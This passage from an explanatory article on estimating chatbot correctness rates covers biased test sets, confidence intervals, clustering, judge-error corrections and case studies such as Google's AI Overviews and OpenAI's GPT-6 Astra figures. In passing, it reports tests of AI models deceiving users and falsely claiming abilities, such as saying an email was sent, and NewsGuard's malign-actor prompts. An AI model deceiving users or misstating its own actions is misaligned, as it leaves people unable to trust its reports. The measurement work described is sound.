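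User-flagged prompts can also favour a new model over an old one. Suppose two models each get 10% of all questions wrong, each model fails the same questions every time, and half of the questions one fails are also failed by the other. If a developer tests both models on the errors that users of the older model flagged, the older model gets all of the questions wrong and the newer one gets half wrong. The newer model seems to have halved the error rate, although the two are equally accurate overall. OpenAI's flagged conversations come from users of its earlier models, so its comparisons may have some of this bias. The bias would be smaller if most of the flagged errors came from models older than the two it compared.

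### Tests built around known falsehoods

Other evaluators start with a false claim and ask chatbots about it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published a test of this kind in August 2026. Starting in February, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about each claim they were checking. They put the question to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models shortly before publishing their fact check, and again afterwards.

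Full Fact found 39 major errors in five months, covering 67 wrong answers because several chatbots often made the same mistake. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Sixty of the 67 wrong answers came before Full Fact had published its article. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so its results can't be turned into an error rate. Those 60 would be 12% of the answers given before publication if Full Fact asked all five models about 100 claims, but 3% if it asked them about 400.

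The reporters asked neutral, non-adversarial questions that people who had seen the claims might well have asked. But the topics were far from typical. Fact-checkers had picked each claim because it was circulating and looked doubtful, and most of the errors concerned images or videos. The test was also harder because Full Fact's own article wasn't yet online for the chatbots to find. Several chatbots corrected their answers once it was published, so a user who asked a week later might have received a better answer.

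OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact used the channel for software developers rather than the apps most people use. OpenAI added that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. These are reasonable objections to treating the results as typical of everyday use. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, when fact checks were already available, so the retest doesn't show what users would have seen at first.

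Wording matters as well as topic. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests chatbots on ten false claims at a time and asks about each claim in three styles (*AI False Claims Monitor*). These include leading questions and prompts written as if by a malign actor (*Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*). In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated the false claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). That rate combines questions a curious user might ask with prompts meant to produce misinformation, so it doesn't measure the risk that a curious user faces.

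Chatbots did better in a later test. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that they mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. NPR and NewsGuard developed the 30 questions together. The claims, chatbots and date all differed from the January test, so the better result doesn't necessarily mean that chatbots had improved.

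Questions can resemble the ones people ask without being a natural sample of them. In February 2025, researchers put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots, and they found half the answers problematic. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that the questions resembled common health queries, but that the researchers designed them to "strain" the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. Patients do ask such questions, but the finding doesn't show that half of all chatbot answers about health are problematic.

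### Hard questions or natural ones

The best argument for hard questions is that they produce enough errors to study. If a chatbot makes a serious error in 1% of its answers, a natural sample of 500 questions will contain about five, too few to learn much about their causes. If it fails on 30% of a harder set, 500 questions will produce about 150 failures. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its difficult prompts, which it uses to detect changes between models. NewsGuard defends its leading and malign-actor prompts by saying that they test chatbots on subjects where the stakes are highest, such as elections and international conflicts. It also considers these subjects among those people are most likely to ask chatbots about.

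A natural sample gives users an error rate for the kinds of questions they ask, which is more useful to them than a rate for questions they would never ask. It also lets developers judge whether an improvement will make a difference in practice. Results on hard prompts can even move in the opposite direction from results in ordinary use. In OpenAI's tests for deception, which is different from factual error, the deception rate in real ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. When OpenAI asked about images it had removed and demanded answers in a strict format, the rate rose from 34.3% to 88.8%.

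An evaluator can combine the two approaches by testing extra questions of a rare but important kind, then weighting the results by how often people ask each kind. Suppose 2% of factual questions concern drug doses, and a chatbot gets 20% of those wrong and 4% of the others. If half the test questions are about doses, the raw error rate is 12%. The weighted rate is 4.3% (0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 4%), and the extra questions also give the evaluator a reliable error rate for dose questions. The method requires knowing each topic's share of questions. OpenAI already sorts ChatGPT prompts by topic for its tests, so it could publish those shares without releasing any conversations.

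## What a correctness rate can and cannot support

Suppose an evaluator draws 100 responses at random from ordinary conversations and finds 80 correct. Readers want to know the chatbot's correctness rate across all such conversations, which may differ from 80% because of chance in the sampling, conversations that repeat one mistake, responses that nobody could judge, and mistakes by the judge. An evaluator can estimate the size of each effect.

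### The margin from sampling

The standard error (SE) measures how much a rate would typically vary from one random sample to the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the usual formula to tests of language models. To get the standard error, multiply the share of correct responses (p) by the share of incorrect ones, divide by the number of responses (n), and take the square root:

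SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 80 correct responses out of 100, the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. A range of one standard error on either side of the measured rate, here 76% to 84%, would contain the true rate in about 68% of such samples. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side, and a 95% interval extends 1.96, so the 95% interval here is 72% to 88%. Halving the margin takes four times as many responses.

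Arawjo writes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that people often mistakenly treat error bars of one standard error as almost certain to contain the true value. AI companies commonly plot such bars, often without a label. Arawjo recommends showing 95% intervals and always labelling them.

The formula also works badly for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that intervals of this kind are fine for thousands of test items but understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than a few hundred. When a rate is close to 100%, the interval can even extend past 100%. In the first seven of Sparrow's released conversations, 47 of 48 usable ratings were "true" or "mostly true", and the formula gives a 95% interval from 94% to 102%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from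 89% to 99.6%.

### Several responses from one conversation

The formula assumes that responses are independent. In conversations, one gap in a chatbot's knowledge can make several replies wrong, as when Sparrow's baseline gave six false replies about the football club Bournemouth. An evaluator therefore learns less about the chatbot from six errors in one conversation than from six errors in separate conversations.

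Miller corrects for this by adding a term that grows when responses from the same group tend to be right or wrong together. If every conversation has the same number of responses (m), and the verdicts on any two responses in a conversation have a correlation of ρ, the correction reduces to:

clustered SE = SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose an evaluator rates 400 responses, four from each of 100 conversations, and finds 82% correct. If the responses are treated as independent, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points. If the correlation between responses in the same conversation, ρ, is 0.2, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, and the standard error rises to 2.4 points. The 400 responses then give the same precision as 250 independent ones (400 / 1.6). If ρ were 1, each conversation would count as a single response.

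Sampling more conversations therefore improves the estimate more than sampling longer ones. With the same correlation, 800 responses from 100 conversations of eight give as much precision as 333 independent responses, while 800 from 200 conversations of four give as much as 500.

The correction can be large. Miller calculated it for Anthropic models on MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that each appear in ten languages. The clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times the ordinary one. Ratings within a chatbot conversation may be more or less correlated than the answers in either test. An evaluator who records which conversation each rating came from can calculate the clustered error without guessing ρ.

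### Recalculating Sparrow's margins

Glaese and colleagues state that the margins in their tables are 90% intervals. They also give the number of responses for some of their results, so readers can check the claim for those results.

| Result | Published margin | Responses | One standard error | 90% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, supported and plausible: 78% | ±2.8 points | 220 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
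| GopherCite, on its own test questions: 59% | ±7.4 points | 121 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Sparrow with search forced, same questions: 54% | ±7.5 points | 121 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

The margin on Sparrow's 78% is one standard error, so the 90% interval should run from about 73% to 83%, not from 75% to 81%. The margins for the six other versions in the same table are also one standard error, but those in the comparison with GopherCite match 90% intervals.

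The paper gives margins for its correctness rates but not the number of responses rated. Sparrow's responses were rated "true" 63% of the time, with a margin of 4.0 points, and the baseline's 44% of the time, with a margin of 4.6. The number of responses can be estimated with n = p(1 − p) / SE², where p is the rate and SE is its standard error. If the margins are one standard error, the rates come from about 146 responses for Sparrow and 116 for the baseline. If they are 90% intervals, the numbers are about 394 and 315.

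The released ratings suggest that the larger numbers are correct. The first seven Sparrow conversations contain 48 usable ratings, about seven each. If Sparrow had only 146, the other 93 conversations would average about one each, even though the researchers had asked participants for follow-up questions. The length of DeepMind's page also fits the larger numbers. Its first 28 rated responses take up about 24,000 of its 524,000 characters, which suggests at least 600 rated responses for the two systems together. The smaller numbers add up to 262 and the larger ones to 709. Only a full count of the ratings on the page, which anyone could make, would settle the matter.

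The margins on the trust ratings could be 90% intervals only if participants had rated about 164 conversations with the baseline and 146 with Sparrow, but the researchers report collecting 100 with each. The margins would fit one standard error for about 61 and 54 conversations, respectively. The paper therefore seems to use one label for two kinds of margin, and some results may be based on fewer conversations than it reports.

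If Sparrow's correctness rate of 82% rests on 394 responses, the published margin of 3.2 points is correct for a 90% interval with independent responses, but it does not account for the grouping of responses into conversations. With about four responses per conversation and a correlation (ρ) of 0.2 between responses in the same conversation, the margin would be 4.0 points. If the rate rests on only about 146 responses, the margin would be 5.3 points before any correction for grouping.

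Sparrow's lead over the baseline holds under either reading. Even with the smaller numbers, the 95% interval for that 19-point lead runs from about 8 to 30 points.

That interval would be narrower if both systems had answered the same questions, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. If two chatbots' scores each have a standard error of two points, their difference has a standard error of 2.8 points when they answer different questions, and 2.0 points when they answer the same ones and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a small difference still takes many questions. In an example with that correlation, Miller calculates that an evaluator needs about 969 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference.

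### Responses that nobody could judge

Glaese and colleagues left "unsure" responses out of Sparrow's correctness rate, although each one makes a claim that is either true or false.

Suppose a rater marks 70 responses true, 20 false and 10 unsure. Excluding the unsure responses, the correctness rate is 70 / 90 = 78%. Across all 100 responses, the rate would be 70% if the unsure ones were all false and 80% if they were all true. Using 78% as the rate for all 100 means assuming that unsure responses are true as often as the rest. This may be too generous, because an invented fact is hard to confirm, so a rater can easily mark it "unsure".

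This uncertainty comes on top of sampling error. For 100 independent responses, the 95% interval around 70% starts at 61%, and the one around 80% ends at 88%. An evaluator who made no assumption about the unsure responses would therefore report a range of 61% to 88%. The usual calculation, which drops them, gives 69% to 86%. Collecting more responses reduces the sampling error, but only better checking can narrow the gap between 70% and 80%.

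### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A judge, whether a rater or a grader, can miss errors or flag correct responses. Sensitivity is the share of incorrect responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of correct responses that it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how to estimate the true share of incorrect responses from the share the judge flags, using both measures in a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

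The responses that a judge flags are a mixture of real errors and false alarms. If the true error rate is π, the observed rate is:

observed rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader flags 10% of responses as wrong, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected error rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 67 are wrong, and the grader flags 53 of them. It also flags 5% of the 933 correct responses, or 47, which makes 100 in all.

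When errors are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity, because most responses are correct and even a small false alarm rate produces many false flags. In this example, the corrected rate would be 10.3% if specificity were 0.98 and 2.8% if it were 0.92. Below 0.90, the formula gives a negative rate, which is a sign that something is wrong with the inputs.

An evaluator has to estimate both figures from a calibration set, a sample that people have also judged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to allocate the calibration examples that narrows the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On the calibration set, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar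 pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968). With only three false alarms among the 94 dissimilar pairs, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

To include this uncertainty in the result, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times. Each time, they drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and drew new values for sensitivity and specificity. They used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. An evaluator of chatbots could do the same, drawing whole conversations instead of papers. The interval would then account for both the grouping of answers within conversations and the judge's mistakes.

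The same formula requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which are missing from the results that OpenAI published with GPT-5. OpenAI reported that people agreed with the grader on 75% of claims, but neither value can be calculated from that figure alone. The table applies the formula to two of the published rates of incorrect claims, using invented values for sensitivity and specificity.

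| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | gpt-5-thinking (observed 4.5%) | o3 (observed 12.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 5.6% | 15.9% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 9.0% | 25.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 3.2% | 20.6% |

gpt-5-thinking's true rate could be less than half of the published figure or twice as high. It stays well ahead of o3 in every row, and the gap in percentage points is always wider than the published 8.2. However, this assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on both models. If gpt-5-thinking's errors are subtler, the grader may miss more of them, and its real lead would be smaller.

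According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula divides by their sum minus 1. If both are 0.60, a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by five percentage points.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a worse case, from a study of chatbots that carry out transactions for users. In one batch of conversations, the judge reported no errors. Without independent human judgements, this result puts no limit on the true error rate, since a judge that never flags anything would produce it too. The paper also warns against mixing units. A sensitivity measured on kinds of failure can't properly correct an error rate measured on turns, and a sensitivity for single claims can't correct a rate for whole responses.

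### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct a grader. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for any situation in which a researcher has a few trustworthy measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning system. It requires no assumptions about how the system makes its predictions. For a chatbot's error rate, the calculation is:

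estimate = grader's error rate on the large sample + (human error rate − grader's error rate) on the small sample

Suppose a grader judges 10,000 responses and flags 10.0% as wrong. People and the grader each judge another 500 responses chosen at random from the same source.

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say wrong | 27 | 7 | 34 |
| People say correct | 24 | 442 | 466 |
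| Total | 51 | 449 | 500 |

In the small sample, people found 6.8% of responses wrong and the grader flagged 10.2%, so the grader overstated the error rate by 3.4 points. Subtracting 3.4 points from 10.0% gives an estimated error rate of 6.6%.

In this example, the 10,000 extra labels add nothing. The standard error of the estimate is 1.14 points, slightly more than the 1.13 points from using the 500 human labels alone. The grader's mistakes add as much noise as its labels remove. *PPI++* (2023) names this as a weakness of the original method and fixes it by giving the grader's labels a weight, λ:

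estimate = human error rate + λ × (grader's rate on the large sample − grader's rate on the small sample)

With λ at 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ at 1 it is the original method. The best value here is about 0.49, which gives 6.8% + 0.49 × (10.0% − 10.2%) = 6.7%, with a standard error of 0.90 points. Getting the same precision without the grader would take about 785 human labels, about 285 more than with it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased, and that a well-chosen λ never makes it less precise than human labels alone.

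Prediction-powered inference saves more human labels when the grader follows the human verdicts closely, but it needs new labels for each chatbot. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, an evaluator can reuse the grader's measured sensitivity and specificity for several chatbots, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out, but only if the grader judges them all equally well. Prediction-powered inference is therefore safer when a chatbot is new, while the Rogan–Gladen correction needs fewer human labels when an evaluator tests many similar chatbots.

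Both methods assume the human labels are correct. If people accept errors as often as DeepMind's raters seem to have, the corrected rate will include the same mistakes. The labelled sample must also be random. If an evaluator mostly sends people responses that the grader flagged, as often happens in a review, the difference between the two rates no longer applies to the other responses.

### When no serious errors turn up

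If an evaluator finds no severe errors in 200 responses, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the chatbot never made any. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the evaluator can ask how large the error rate (r) could be while leaving a 5% chance of seeing no errors in n responses:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r is roughly 3 / n

A chatbot that makes severe errors in 1.5% of its responses would make 15,000 of them in a million responses, yet a test of 200 responses would find none about one time in 20. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses without a severe error.

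These figures assume independent responses and a judge who notices every severe error. If the 200 responses come from 50 conversations and errors always affect a whole conversation, the limit is about 6%. If the responses are independent but the judge notices only one severe error in five, the limit is about 7.5%. An evaluator therefore needs to test the judge on known severe errors before claiming that severe errors are very rare.

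### Tens of millions of wrong answers an hour

In Oumi's audit, about 9% of Google's AI Overviews answered a SimpleQA question wrongly. Newspapers extrapolated this rate to all Google searches. The Miami Herald, attributing the analysis to Oumi, reported that Google processes more than five trillion searches a year and so gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, or hundreds of thousands every minute.

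The arithmetic is right. A year has 8,760 hours, so five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. Nine per cent of that is 51 million an hour, or 856,000 a minute.

But the calculation assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and that overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA's questions. Many searches don't produce an overview, and Webb describes how Oumi's own program had to allow for this. The table shows how many wrong overviews there would be per hour under other assumptions.

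| Share of searches with an overview | 1% wrong | 3% wrong | 9% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.3 million |
| 50% | 2.9 million | 8.6 million | 25.7 million |
| 100% | 5.7 million | 17.1 million | 51.4 million |

The totals differ by a factor of 45, and sampling error adds far less uncertainty than that. With Oumi's 1,609 usable overviews, the 95% interval for the error rate is roughly 7% to 10%, or 41 to 56 million wrong overviews an hour under the newspaper's assumptions. Testing more SimpleQA questions would narrow that range but would not make the projection much more reliable.

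The number could also be higher. Oumi's 9% leaves out overviews whose only errors were on side points. Ordinary searches may also be harder than SimpleQA in some respects, such as when they concern breaking news. The same article describes a man who asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview said there were no credible reports of his death, and it appeared directly above a news story about it.

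Oumi's rate supports the statement that AI Overviews got about one in eleven SimpleQA questions wrong in February 2026. Google probably also gives millions of wrong answers an hour, since even the lowest figure in the table is above a million. "Tens of millions" is a stronger claim, because at a 9% error rate about two fifths of all searches would have to show an overview for the number to reach 20 million. Google could narrow this range by publishing the share of searches with an overview and the error rate on a random sample of them.

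### GPT-6 Astra's changing hallucination rate

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published a "hallucination" rate with it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the rate changed twice in about a day.

| Version of the announcement | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September, early afternoon | 4.2% | 12.2% |
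| 3 September, late afternoon | 2% | 9.4% |
| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the software around it and the test run. It said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of how the models available to users perform. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the accompanying system card gave barely any details about this test and left out the number of test items.

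Without the number of test items, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether noise explains the change. If the test had 200 items, the 95% margin of error around 4.2% would be nearly three percentage points, and a second run could easily give 2%. If it had 10,000, the margin would be 0.4 points, and chance would be a very poor explanation. For two independent samples, a drop from 4.2% to 2% is within the usual 95% limits if each sample has fewer than about 475 items. Runs that reuse the same questions should differ less, so the test would probably have to be even smaller for chance to explain the drop.

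The changes also probably weren't due to chance. Both models' rates fell by two to three points at the same time, as they would if OpenAI had changed the grader, the questions or a setting. Both then returned to exactly their original values, which suggests that OpenAI restored the first results instead of running a third test. Astra did better than Sol in every version, so the ranking seems reliable. How far Astra leads is less clear, because its rate was 66% lower than Sol's in the first version and 79% lower in the second.

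The rate may not measure whether factual answers are correct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists it under "Alignment" as an "internal hallucination benchmark". The text above it describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which tests for misleading claims about the model's own abilities, and says that Astra makes such claims a third as often as Sol. The listed rates, 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, have about the same ratio, so the two descriptions probably refer to the same test. If so, 4.2% is not the chance that an answer from Astra is false, because a model could do well on the test by never falsely claiming to have sent an email and still get historical dates wrong.

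OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of factual errors on user-flagged conversations. The test measures how often a response contains any error and how often the new model repeats the error the user reported. OpenAI's description of the test gives neither the number of conversations nor a margin of error.

OpenAI reports its results better elsewhere in the same document, where it prints 95% intervals beside its scores for resistance to harmful requests. When it later found a misconfiguration in its tests of health advice, it corrected the scores and added a dated note explaining why. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift shortly before a launch, and that companies should report what they changed when they revise a test.

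### What to publish with a correctness rate

Suppose an evaluator randomly chooses 100 conversations and takes four factual responses from each. Raters mark 320 of the 400 responses correct, 60 incorrect and 20 unsure. Between 80% and 85% of these responses are correct, depending on how many of the unsure ones are. If the correlation between responses in the same conversation (ρ) is 0.2, the 95% margins extend this range to between 75% and 89%. The evaluator could write: "Based on a random sample of conversations from November 2026, we estimate that between 75% and 89% of the chatbot's factual responses were correct, allowing for sampling error and responses that raters could not judge."

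Miller recommends publishing the number of questions, the number of groups they come from and the standard error next to every score. For a correctness rate from conversations, readers also need to know:

- which version of the chatbot the evaluator tested, on what dates, and whether it could search the web
- where the questions came from, and which ones the evaluator left out
- whether the rate counts claims or whole responses, and whether minor errors count
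- how many responses were correct, incorrect, unsure, not applicable or abstentions
- whether the margin is one standard error or a confidence interval, at what level, and whether it allows for responses from the same conversation
- who or what judged the responses, whether the judge saw the chatbot's evidence, and what the judge's sensitivity and specificity were on how many human-checked examples
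- what changed, and why, if the evaluator revises the rate after publication.
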